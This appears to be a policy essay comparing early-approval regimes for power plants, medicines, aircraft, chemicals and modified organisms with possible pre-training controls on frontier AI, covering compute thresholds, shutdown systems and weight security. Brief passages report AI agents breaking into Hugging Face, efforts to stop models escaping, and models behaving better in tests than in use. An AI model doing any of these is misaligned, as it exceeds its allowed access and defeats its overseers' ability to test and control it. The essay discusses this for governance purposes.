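Under New Source Review, a programme Congress added to the Clean Air Act in 1977, a company needs a permit before it builds a large new source of air pollution, such as a power station or factory. Where the air already meets federal standards, the programme covers new plants that could emit at least 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the industry. These plants must use the best available pollution controls, and plants in more polluted areas face a stricter standard. Controls are cheaper to build in than to add later, which is one reason to require them this early. EPA's *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* (2026) cites testimony to Congress that equipment for removing sulphur from exhaust gas cost 25 per cent less when a company installed it during construction.

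A company must have its permit before it can "begin actual construction". Since 1980, EPA's regulations have defined this as starting permanent physical work on an "emissions unit", meaning any part of a plant that emits or could emit a regulated pollutant. Without a permit, a company could order equipment, clear the site and level the ground, but it couldn't lay foundations or underground pipes for the unit. In 1986 EPA extended the ban to anything needed to accommodate an emissions unit, and in 1993 it objected to building a retaining wall without a permit.

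EPA drew the line this early for the reason Douglas had given. In an October 1978 memorandum, it warned that refusing a permit would be extremely difficult if part of a project would then stand idle, so it was better to stop construction at once than to have what EPA, like Douglas, called a "white elephant" later. In 1995 EPA added that companies might exploit this by making a costly investment and then arguing that a refusal would unreasonably interfere with it. A year later it called such spending "equity in the ground". The nuclear regulator had told companies that they were building at their own risk, but EPA did not trust that warning to be enough.

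The EPA has now changed its position. In September 2025 it told an Arizona county that it could let the chipmaker TSMC build the core and shell of a factory before obtaining an air permit. In May 2026 the agency proposed a new national definition, under which a company would need the permit only before starting physical work on the equipment or components that emit pollution. The company could first build foundations, walls and roofs, provided they had no features specifically and uniquely designed for that equipment.

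EPA bases the change mainly on the wording of the Act. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, and EPA now believes it must follow the single best reading. On that reading, the Act regulates the construction of things that emit pollution, not the balance of power between regulators and applicants. EPA also thinks companies should be free to risk their own money, for example by finishing foundations before winter. It sets aside "as a general matter" whether the old policy had merit, so it makes a legal argument against the early line and leaves Douglas's point about incentives largely unanswered.

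The proposal's opponents make both kinds of argument. In *Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026), the attorneys general of Illinois, California, 14 other states and the District of Columbia, with several other officials, argue that the Act requires a permit before a company builds any part of a major polluting facility. They add that modern plants are designed as a whole, so it makes little sense to separate the parts that emit from the rest. *Help Stop Data Centers from Polluting Your Air*, an NRDC Action Fund campaign page, argues that once a company has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a half-finished site, the pressure to approve it becomes overwhelming. Comparing how often agencies refuse permits before and after such spending would test that claim better than either side's rhetoric.

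The new definition was still a proposal in late September 2026, according to the National Law Review's *What's New in New Source Review?* (2026). By then EPA had completed a related rule, which takes effect on 26 October. Large polluters need an operating permit as well as a preconstruction permit, and the rule prevents officials from using the operating permit to reopen decisions made in the preconstruction permit, as long as the public had a chance to comment on those decisions and challenge them in court. Part 52 similarly makes an early decision hard to reopen. But if EPA also adopts its new definition, companies could spend much more before the preconstruction permit is decided, and officials would have less room to correct that decision afterwards.

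A separate proposal would end the federal requirement to notify the public about permits for smaller sources of emissions. A lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center told Marketplace (*Proposed EPA rollbacks could nix public comment requirements for data centers*, 2026) that these "minor" sources include big industrial sites, such as data centres, that have agreed to limit their emissions to qualify. EPA replied that states would remain free to choose their own process. Early permits rely partly on neighbours hearing about a project in time to object. In a state that dropped the notice, they might not hear of it until building began.

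### Why early permits work here, and what carries over to AI

A reactor or a power station can't move. The regulator at Lake Erie could ask how many people lived nearby, and the company could not avoid the question by running the reactor elsewhere. A data centre is also a fixed site, but an AI developer can often train its model in a different one, and can copy the finished weights to another country.

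Construction is also slow and easy to see. Vogtle 3 took more than ten years to get from its licence to commercial operation, which gave inspectors time to watch the work and the public time to object. Building a data centre is also slow and visible, but training a model inside it is much less so. Pre-training takes weeks or months, and from outside it may look much like any other heavy computing. Even a review as fast as the 2025 order requires for nuclear plants could take longer than the training run it was supposed to precede. An authority that wanted to approve each run would need a much quicker procedure, or it would have to approve the developer and its facilities in advance.

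Engineers can work out much of a reactor's hazard from its design. The plans for the Lake Erie reactor included a steel shield that could contain an explosion equal to 1,000 pounds of TNT, more than any expert in the case thought likely. The Commission still had unanswered questions about that reactor, but it knew which accidents to ask about. By contrast, nobody can reliably work out a frontier model's abilities from its training plan. Fixing criteria early, as Part 52 does, could still work for things that a developer controls and an inspector can check, such as protection against theft of the weights.

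The potential financial loss also differs. A finished reactor that never goes into service is close to worthless, as Shoreham showed, whereas a developer whose trained model is blocked can still reuse the chips and buildings. The momentum Douglas described may therefore be weaker for a single model than for a reactor, although a developer that had promised the model to investors and customers would still press hard for approval.

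Finally, a reactor operator needs the regulator's approval again before the main danger begins. An unfuelled reactor can't melt down, and loading the fuel is a distinct step that the NRC can forbid until the tests are complete. A legislature could also require an AI developer to seek permission a second time, at release or before internal use, but AI training has no clear equivalent of loading fuel. Someone could steal the weights before training ends, and Anthropic's staff were already using snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during its late-stage training. Some of the danger that an inspection is meant to prevent could therefore arise before an authority inspects the finished model.

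## Approval of medicines, aircraft, chemicals and modified organisms

Regulators of medicines, aircraft, chemicals and modified organisms approve a design or substance that companies will reproduce many times. Trained models are also copied, so these approvals are a closer comparison than a reactor permit, which covers one plant on one site. If the regulator misses a flaw, every copy has it, and the harm depends largely on whether anyone can recall the copies.

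### From animal tests to the pharmacy

In the United States, a company must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it first tests a new drug on people. The application must include the results of laboratory and animal tests. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency orders a "clinical hold" or gives permission sooner. This is a form of deemed approval, in which permission counts as given if the authority does not act by its deadline.

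The FDA can also put an ongoing trial on hold. According to FDA's *IND application procedures clinical hold*, officials normally try to settle the problem with the company first, but they can skip this step if patients face an immediate and serious risk, and they can give the order by telephone. When the FDA wrote these rules, one commenter wanted most holds to wait until the company had exhausted its appeals. The FDA replied in *New drug antibiotic and biologic drug product regulations part 3* that the procedure had to suit a process that gives reviewers little time to decide. Deemed approval is easier to defend here because the FDA can still step in later and the first trials expose few people.

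More people then receive the drug as evidence accumulates. Phase 1 trials test for basic toxicity, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase 2 trials test the drug on up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 trials may involve several thousand. Phase 3 provides most of the safety data, because larger and longer studies are more likely to reveal rare or delayed side effects. According to the FDA, only about 25 to 30 per cent of drugs get past this phase, so most that reach it never go on general sale.

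The company can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it, even if the agency misses its deadline. The law requires "substantial evidence" that the drug works. The FDA long took this to mean two good clinical trials, but since 1997 it has been able to accept one trial with confirmatory evidence, as Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026) explains. After approval, the company must report harmful side effects and may have to run further trials. The FDA can inspect the company's factories, require new warnings on the label or withdraw the drug.

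The FDA is trying to shorten the first step. In June 2026 it asked for comments on a pilot programme in which companies would prepare applications with research institutions and submit them in parts. The FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) says better applications should reduce the need for holds. It also says that some companies submit more manufacturing data than a first trial requires and could save 6 to 12 months by submitting only what is necessary.

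### Accelerated approval and the trials that came late

Since 1992, the FDA has been able to approve some drugs for serious diseases before anyone knows whether they help patients live longer or feel better. The company shows that the drug improves a surrogate measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. It must then run a confirmatory trial to test for that benefit. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) cites previous research which found that this process gave patients important drugs about three years sooner.

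Many of the confirmatory trials ran late. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) examined 177 trials that the FDA had required for drugs approved between 2012 and mid-2021. The FDA had allowed a median of 3.5 years for each. By September 2021, 100 of the trials had been completed or had reached their deadlines, and 54 of these were late. Companies had met 27 of the late requirements, a median of one year after the deadline. They had withdrawn the drug's approved use in three cases, and the remaining 24 trials were still unfinished, a median of 1.8 years overdue. Trials of cancer drugs were late less often (39 of 84) than trials of drugs for other diseases (15 of 16).

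The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) reported a lower rate in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. The FDA granted 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021, and 104 of them still had incomplete trials. Of those, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date, and four had trials between 5 and almost 12 years overdue. This count excluded trials that companies had finished late and included many not yet due, which helps explain why Deshmukh and colleagues found a higher share. Medicare and Medicaid, the government's two large health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on the drugs with overdue trials.

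A more favourable count relies partly on revised deadlines. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* looked at 30 approvals that had waited more than 3.2 years for confirmation and classed 22 as on time. But 12 of those were on time only by a revised schedule, so 10 of the 30 were keeping to the original one. Some original deadlines were also generous. *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* notes that the FDA gave the maker of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug it approved in 2021, nine years to complete the confirmatory trial.

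A drug could stay on sale after a failed trial. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* found eight drug uses for which a confirmatory trial had failed to show a benefit. Only one was withdrawn because of the failure, more than 11 years after approval, although three others later succeeded in different trials. When the FDA tried to withdraw Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, against its maker's wishes, the process took two and a half years, compared with 207 days for the review that led to its approval, according to AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal*.

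These delays occur partly because the FDA has less leverage once it has approved a drug. It can no longer refuse approval, and its main threat is to take a possible treatment away from seriously ill people. The trial also becomes harder to run, because patients who can get the drug from their own doctor have less reason to join a study that might give them something else. Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA* reports that some companies had not settled a trial plan or enrolled a single patient more than a year after approval.

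Congress responded in December 2022 by letting the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be "underway prior to approval, or within a specified time period" afterwards, as quoted in FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025). The FDA can also set enrolment targets, milestones and a completion date, according to FDA Law Blog's *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence enough* (2025). Under the U.S. Code, companies must report their progress every 180 days, and the FDA must publish the information. The 2022 law also created a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs.

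A planned confirmatory trial is not enough for the FDA. Under its draft guidance of January 2025, officials would consider how many patients had enrolled and how many trial sites were active, with some flexibility for rare diseases, according to BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials ‘Underway’*. *Accelerated approval and confirmatory trials*, by Premier Research, a company that runs trials for drug makers, describes a drug that the FDA declined to approve in 2024. Its confirmatory study was still comparing doses and had not begun to enrol patients for the part that would test the benefit.

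There is some evidence that starting confirmatory trials early speeds up full approval. Tibau and colleagues studied 102 uses of cancer drugs that moved from accelerated to full approval. Full approval took a median of 2.78 years if the confirmatory trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval, compared with 5.59 years if it wasn't. This difference may overstate what a legal requirement would achieve, because companies may start trials sooner for drugs they expect to succeed, and the study found that the most beneficial drugs reached full approval faster. The study covers only approvals granted up to 2022, so it can't show whether the new law has worked.

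Waiting for complete evidence would also have harmed some patients. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 179,000 Medicare patients gained early access to cancer drugs approved between 2012 and 2020. Early access added about 76,000 years of life, but three approvals accounted for 68 per cent of the gain. Fewer than half of the patients received a drug for a use that was shown to extend life, and 17 per cent received one for a use that companies or the FDA later withdrew. Early access cost Medicare about $20 billion more.

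An AI authority could face the same choice if a developer wanted to release a model before outsiders had finished testing it. Experience with medicines suggests that, before giving permission, the authority should at least require the tests to be under way, with access arranged and a date set for the results. It would have much less leverage if it accepted a promise to organise the tests later.

### Aircraft and the grounding of the 737 MAX

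Aviation law distinguishes between a design and the aircraft built from it. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate when a manufacturer has shown that a design meets the safety rules. A production certificate allows the manufacturer to build copies under an approved quality system. Each aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. Prototypes have to fly before the design is certified, so the FAA gives them experimental certificates that restrict their use.

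Manufacturers often modify an existing design, and the FAA can then amend the old type certificate after reviewing mainly what has changed. Boeing's 737 MAX was certified this way in March 2017, 50 years after the first 737. Its larger engines altered how it handled, and Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically based on the reading of a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, but some of the FAA engineers who worked on the certification did not know about the change. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf.

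In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA told pilots how to respond but let the aircraft keep flying. In an internal analysis that December, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a software fix. In March 2019 the same software contributed to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people. China and many other countries grounded the MAX within days, and the FAA did so on 13 March.

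The grounding stopped airlines from carrying passengers on any of their nearly 400 MAX aircraft. The FAA lifted its order in November 2020, after 20 months, but each aircraft needed new software and other changes before it could return to service, and pilots needed new training. The FAA also decided to inspect newly built MAX aircraft itself before issuing their airworthiness certificates, a task it had previously delegated to Boeing.

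Authorities could ground every airliner of a given type because airliners are hard to hide. Each one has a registration number and a known operator, and it needs an airport. Nobody keeps a comparable register of the people who have downloaded an open-weight model.

The MAX also shows that a regulator might not recall a product as soon as it has reason to, even when it has the power. In the earlier worked example, recall began after a fifth of the harm had occurred. The first MAX crash killed 189 of the 346 people who died. The other 157 died more than four months later, and the FAA could have grounded the fleet before then. But airlines already depended on the aircraft, and the FAA would have had to justify a very costly order on incomplete evidence.

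### Notice before making a new chemical

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covers most industrial chemicals in the United States. A company must notify EPA at least 90 days before it manufactures or imports a new chemical, one that isn't on the agency's inventory. The notice describes the chemical's structure, its intended uses, the expected volume and how workers might be exposed. The company must include the test data it has, but the Act does not generally require it to run safety tests before sending the notice.

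EPA therefore often has to decide with little direct evidence. In the 2000s it estimated that only about 15 per cent of notices contained health or safety test data. Its scientists fill some of the gaps by comparing a new chemical with similar ones whose effects they know. This is less reliable than a clinical trial, but it lets EPA assess many substances before anyone makes them in quantity.

Until 2016, a company could start production if EPA took no action within the review period. The agency generally needed some evidence that the chemical might be dangerous, or that people would be heavily exposed to it, before it could demand tests. That evidence was hard to obtain without tests, so manufacturers tended to benefit when little was known about a chemical.

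Since the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act of 2016, EPA has had to reach a decision on every notice before manufacture can begin. If it finds that a chemical is unlikely to present an unreasonable risk, the company can proceed. If the chemical may present such a risk, or EPA lacks the information to judge, the agency must impose the restrictions needed to protect people and the environment. It can't consider costs when judging the risk.

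The 2016 Act also changed who bears the burden of a late decision. If EPA misses its deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait. EPA has often missed the 90-day target since then, and manufacturers complain about the delays. A legislature that wanted to review AI models before release would also have to decide what happens when a review is late. Deeming a model approved at the deadline would put the risk of a slow review on the public, whereas a rule like the 2016 one would make developers and people who could have benefited from the model wait.

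Once a company begins producing a new chemical and reports this to EPA, the agency adds the chemical to its inventory, and other companies can then make it without sending their own notice. Any restrictions in EPA's original order bind only the company that received it, so the agency often issues a separate rule requiring others to notify it before using the chemical in ways the order would not allow. Conditions on the developer of an open-weight model would leave a similar gap, because they would not automatically bind someone who downloaded and changed the model.

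EPA can stop a factory from making a chemical and ban its sale, but it usually can't recover what has already dispersed. American companies made PCBs, a group of chemicals used in electrical equipment, for almost half a century before a ban took effect in 1979, and PCBs are still present in rivers and fish.

### Modified organisms and the step-by-step principle

The European Union has separate rules for keeping modified organisms contained and for releasing them into the environment. Its directive on contained use covers genetically modified micro-organisms, such as bacteria in a laboratory or an industrial tank. The user assesses the risk of the work and assigns the work to one of four classes, which determine the protective measures. The user must also notify the national authority before first using a building for such work.

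Under the directive, the type of permission needed depends on the danger of the work. For low-risk work in a building that has not housed such work before, the user can start after 45 days if the authority doesn't object. For moderate- or high-risk work, the user must wait for written consent. The directive therefore treats silence as approval only where a mistake would probably do limited damage. American drug law, by contrast, applies the same 30-day rule to all first trials in humans, however dangerous the drug is.

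A second directive, from 2001, governs the deliberate release of modified organisms into the environment. Both field trials and sales require written consent. Consent to sell lasts at most ten years before renewal, during which the company must monitor the organism's effects. According to the preamble, living organisms can reproduce and cross borders, and the effects of releasing them may be irreversible.

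For this reason the directive adopts a step-by-step principle. A developer should reduce containment and increase the scale of release gradually, taking each step only if earlier results indicate that it is safe. A crop might move from a laboratory to a greenhouse, then to a small field trial, and later to commercial farms. Before putting a modified organism on the market, the developer must also test it in the kinds of environment that its use could affect.

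An organism that reproduces is the nearest parallel to a model's weights, because one escaped organism or leaked copy can be enough to lose control. Unlike weights, organisms can spread without human help, but they may die out in unsuitable conditions. A person or program has to copy weights, but the copies are perfect, cost almost nothing and can cross the world in minutes.

Under the step-by-step principle, a hosted AI model would count as still partly contained. The developer could begin with limited internal use, then host the model for a few partners and later for the public. It would publish the weights only if the evidence from each earlier step supported doing so. Arrow and Fisher's analysis of irreversible steps supports the same order.

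The principle works only if containment holds during the early steps. In 2003, before the developer of a herbicide-resistant grass had permission to sell it, pollen from a field trial in Oregon fertilised other grass up to 21 kilometres away. Modified plants were still growing wild in the region years later. The theft of a model's weights during internal testing would defeat the principle in the same way.

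### An FDA for frontier AI?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told Congress in 2023 that the United States should create an FDA-like system for AI. *An FDA for AI* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines the idea. It defines "approval regulation" as a system in which a firm must test a product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. Neither a testing requirement alone nor a licence that doesn't depend on tests meets this definition.

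The FDA's testing requirements and its power to refuse approval reinforce each other. Companies design and run trials to the agency's requirements because it can refuse approval. They also expect to return with new drugs, which usually earn more than old ones, so they have a reason to protect their reputation with the agency. Frontier AI developers also depend on a steady flow of new products, so a similar incentive could work for them.

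Carpenter and Ezell say the system also works for medicines because the regulator can identify the product, since a drug is a particular molecule. Results from thousands of patients can be combined because they all took the same thing. An AI model is harder to define, because further training or changes to the software around it can make earlier test results unreliable. The developer of a hosted model can at least keep a record of every version.

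Medical regulators also know many of the dangers to look for. Researchers can define and measure liver damage, for example, and estimate how often a drug causes it. For AI, Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can reliably list the possible harms, let alone assign probabilities to them. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, tends to cover situations that people have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better in tests than in use.

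A drug regulator can see most of what it needs to. Companies have to register their trials with the FDA, hospitals and outside scientists take part in them, and insurers are unlikely to pay for an unapproved drug. AI developers, by contrast, can run tests privately and may not record them all. For comparison, American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Even in medicine, supervision is patchy. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies.

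The regulator must also detect firms that break the rules. Frontier developers are few and well known, and a large training run needs so much computing power that data-centre operators could notice it. But cheaper training methods could allow many smaller groups to build powerful models, and developers could move to countries with weaker rules. Carpenter and Ezell think international agreement matters more for AI than for medicines because a dangerous model can spread across borders.

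A failed drug usually sits unused and harms nobody, so the FDA can concentrate on trials and sales. But an AI model can be stolen or misused even if it is never released. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval for some activities before release, such as a large training run or the operation of a data centre that stores dangerous models.

They conclude that the conditions for effective approval regulation may not yet exist for frontier AI. They think the greatest obstacles are the difficulty of enforcing tests and restrictions and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They don't rule the idea out. Drug regulation also took decades to develop. Congress gave the federal government power to remove harmful drugs from the market in 1906, but didn't require review before sale until the 1930s or proof of effectiveness until 1962. Regulators could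 use lighter rules for AI, such as registration and reporting, to learn how to design stricter ones.

Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge the main weakness of this gradual approach, that a severe disaster could happen before the lessons are learned. They also draw their list of conditions from medicine, an industry with some of the best evidence. But the EPA reviews new chemicals without large trials, and the EU requires containment before anyone knows exactly what a modified organism will do. Some binding conditions therefore don't need evidence as good as a drug trial's.

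The table compares the American rules for nuclear plants, medicines, aircraft and chemicals with the EU rules for modified organisms.

| Industry | First binding check | What the authority knows by then | Can anyone recall the copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Before construction | The site and either the general type of reactor or its full design | There is no copy to recall; the regulator can order a plant to shut down |
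| Medicines | 30 days before the first human trial can begin | Results from laboratory and animal tests | Unsold and unused stock, yes; doses that patients have taken, no |
| Aircraft | Before a prototype's first flight | The design, calculations and results of ground tests | Yes; authorities can ground every registered aircraft |
| Chemicals | At least 90 days before manufacture or import | The structure, planned uses and often little test data | Stock, in part; chemicals that have dispersed, rarely |
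| Modified organisms | Before the first contained use in a building | The original organism, the planned change and the user's risk assessment | Usually yes while contained; possibly never after release |

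## Conditions before and during training

Before training starts, an authority can examine a developer's plans, computers and staff, and set sensible conditions on how the developer works. It has no model to test, so it has little basis for deciding what the finished model may do. No American or European law yet requires official permission for a frontier training run. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily paused or postponed training, and both now say they want legislation.

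### What an authority can require before it knows a model's abilities

Some precautions are worth taking whatever capabilities the model turns out to have. A developer can protect the weights against theft, maintain a way to stop the training run, notify the authority of its plans and write a test plan. An inspector can check all of these before the run, because they concern the developer's systems and procedures.

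A "Control Room" at OpenAI can stop model output in research work within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's safety practices. OpenAI built it into the shared systems that run its models, so it works even if a research team has no shutdown procedure of its own. An inspector could test such a system with a drill before a training run begins.

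Someone still has to order the shutdown. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after the company's monitoring detects worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of an important security boundary, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An hour could therefore pass before anyone orders a shutdown that takes 35 seconds. A condition on the time from the first sign of trouble to the shutdown would be more useful than one on the shutdown alone.

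Notifying the authority of a planned training run is a small burden for the developer. The notice could state how much computation the run will use, where and when it will take place, and how the developer will protect the weights. The authority could then inspect the site and find qualified testers. A test plan would also state which dangerous abilities the developer will look for, when it will test for them, and how it will respond to a bad result.

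Limits suited to a particular danger are harder to set before training. An authority might want a model to refuse requests for help with viruses, or might want only approved laboratories to use it, but nobody knows yet whether the model will be good enough at biology to need either limit. A biology rule could burden a model that turns out to be poor at biology and fail to cover one that is unexpectedly good at finding flaws in software.

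Specialised models are a partial exception, because their training data reveal their purpose. President Biden's 2023 order set the reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold.

### Why protection against theft has to come first

The weights are worthless when training begins, but the developer saves snapshots during the run, and each one is a complete copy of the model at that stage. A thief who takes a late snapshot gets most of what the developer has paid for and can continue the training elsewhere. The developer can improve a model's filters after release, but improving security after a theft has no effect on the stolen copy.

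The file is also easy to move. For example, a model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up 2 terabytes. A thief could copy it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours. If the developer limited all outgoing traffic from the cluster to 10 megabits per second, the same theft would take more than 18 days, giving staff longer to notice it. Researchers have to organise their work around such a limit, so it is easier to introduce before a training run than during one.

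Attackers don't have to use the network. In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, including bribing employees and breaking into the building. Smith gives the example of a competing country stealing a model during training from a poorly secured computing cluster.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how disruptive it is to add protection later. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company strengthened the barriers around its research systems. OpenAI reports that this took substantial engineering work and caused great cost and delay. In mid-August, many tasks involving its Astra model were still on hold, waiting for staff to move them to a more secure environment. The company was mainly trying to stop models from escaping, but isolated networks and tighter access controls also hinder thieves.

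Anthropic chose to postpone training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Amodei, its chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. An authority could require developers to improve security before training, with an inspector deciding whether the protection was good enough.

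### Laws and proposals since 2023

The American government began with reporting requirements. Biden's order of October 2023 required companies to report planned and ongoing training, how they protected model weights, and the results of red-teaming. Owners of computing clusters had to report any that could theoretically perform more than 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the reporting threshold for models, 10^26 operations, in about 12 days, though real training is slower. The government could therefore expect to hear about a cluster before a developer used it for a reportable training run.

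In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, noted soon afterwards that many rules stemming from the order remained in place until agencies could rescind them. Even the early warning the order gave officials therefore depended on who was president.

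California's legislature went further in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before the first training run, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down fully, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million of damage, and when it would order a shutdown. Further duties would have applied before the developer released the model or used it for anything beyond training and evaluation.

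SB 1047 required general precautions early and an assessment of the particular model later. No official had to approve the protocol, but the state's attorney general could sue. If a first violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether people would use a system in a high-risk setting. The point about settings is a weak objection to the duties before training, because stolen weights are dangerous wherever the developer meant to use the model. His point about size is more serious and applies to every law that relies on a compute threshold.

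The EU's AI Act also requires notice, with a lower threshold. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Before a model's first training run, developers usually estimate the computation it will need as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, that the model processes. The 6 is the sum of about two operations per weight to predict each token and about four to work out how to correct the weights. A model with 500 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 4.5 × 10^25 operations.

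The two-week notice period begins when the developer knows that the model will pass the threshold, so a developer with a settled plan may have to notify the Commission before training starts. If this run lasted 90 days at a steady rate, it would pass 10^25 operations on day 20. If the notice period began only then, the Commission might not hear about the model until day 34, more than a third of the way through training.

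The notice doesn't stop the training run. The Act also requires developers to evaluate these models, reduce systemic risks and secure the models and their infrastructure, but it is less clear how far these duties apply during training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with the EU Act and a 2025 California transparency law. Its risk procedures cover released models, but they cover internal models only in some cases, where the risk is that a model might get around human oversight.

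In January 2024, Smith proposed separate licences for hardware, training and deployment, which would give an authority stronger control. Security conditions would fit best in the hardware licence, because the building and network change little between training runs. An inspector could approve these once, and the training licence could then involve a quicker check of the developer's plan.

Smith suggests that the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency could issue the licences. Commerce has experience with export controls on chips, while Energy has national laboratories and has long protected nuclear secrets. He thinks speed may be the agency's most important quality, but says the federal government lacks expertise in machine learning. An understaffed agency with the power to refuse licences could delay training without making it much safer.

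### Whether compute thresholds still work

Caputo argues that compute thresholds made sense while larger initial training runs drove progress. Under scaling laws, a model's prediction errors fall steadily as developers add computation and data, so regulators could roughly forecast what a run would produce. Training also needed so many chips that only a few companies could afford it.

By early 2025 he saw signs that this period was ending. Leading developers were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs, and suitable text was becoming scarce. He cites an estimate that the world's stock is about 300 trillion tokens, while leading models used about 15 trillion. Developers were also improving results through "reasoning", in which a model uses more computation on a problem before answering. A threshold based on training doesn't include that computation.

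Later events support part of this argument. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning and future generations of GPT-6. One initial training run can therefore lead to several generations of models, and a notice about that run might arrive long before the developer creates the most dangerous version. But the run Anthropic delayed was a pre-training run, so at least one leading developer still thinks these runs matter enough to postpone one.

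A law can cover some newer training methods by counting all training computation together. If a first run used 8 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning used another 3 × 10^25, neither would pass a threshold of 10^26, but the total would. Caputo doubted that the EU Act's reference to "cumulative" training computation could cover reasoning models without stretching its meaning. In guidelines published after he wrote, the Commission counted further training and the production of artificial training data toward the total. The computation a model uses to answer questions after training still doesn't count.

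A compute threshold is therefore better for deciding which developers should give notice and protect their weights than for deciding which models are dangerous. Training at this scale is expensive, so the weights are worth stealing even if the model has no unusual abilities. A badly placed threshold also does less damage if it triggers only general precautions.

### Fixed criteria with checks during training

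An authority could set criteria before a training run and require the developer to test the model against them at fixed points during the run. The American nuclear regulator's acceptance criteria work in a similar way. But a reactor test confirms something the designers intended, such as a pump's flow rate, whereas a test during training may reveal an ability that nobody planned. The criteria therefore have to be conditional. For example, if a model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, the developer must have specified safeguards in place before training continues.

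Many companies have already written such criteria. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by an organisation that tests AI models, counts twelve company policies, which typically provide for tests during training and both before and after deployment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches a "Critical" level of ability, even if the company has no plans to release it. In August 2026 OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached this level in cybersecurity. It then began to monitor all use of Astra with tools, having previously required such monitoring only for training and evaluation.

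A model's abilities tend to improve each time its training computation grows by some multiple, so a developer might test it at every doubling. In a steady 90-day run, tests would fall on about days 11, 22, 45 and 90. The last gap would be 45 days, which is long enough for the model to gain a dangerous ability and be stolen. A sensible rule would therefore also limit the number of days between tests. It would need a safety margin as well, because further training can bring out abilities that a test of an unfinished model misses.

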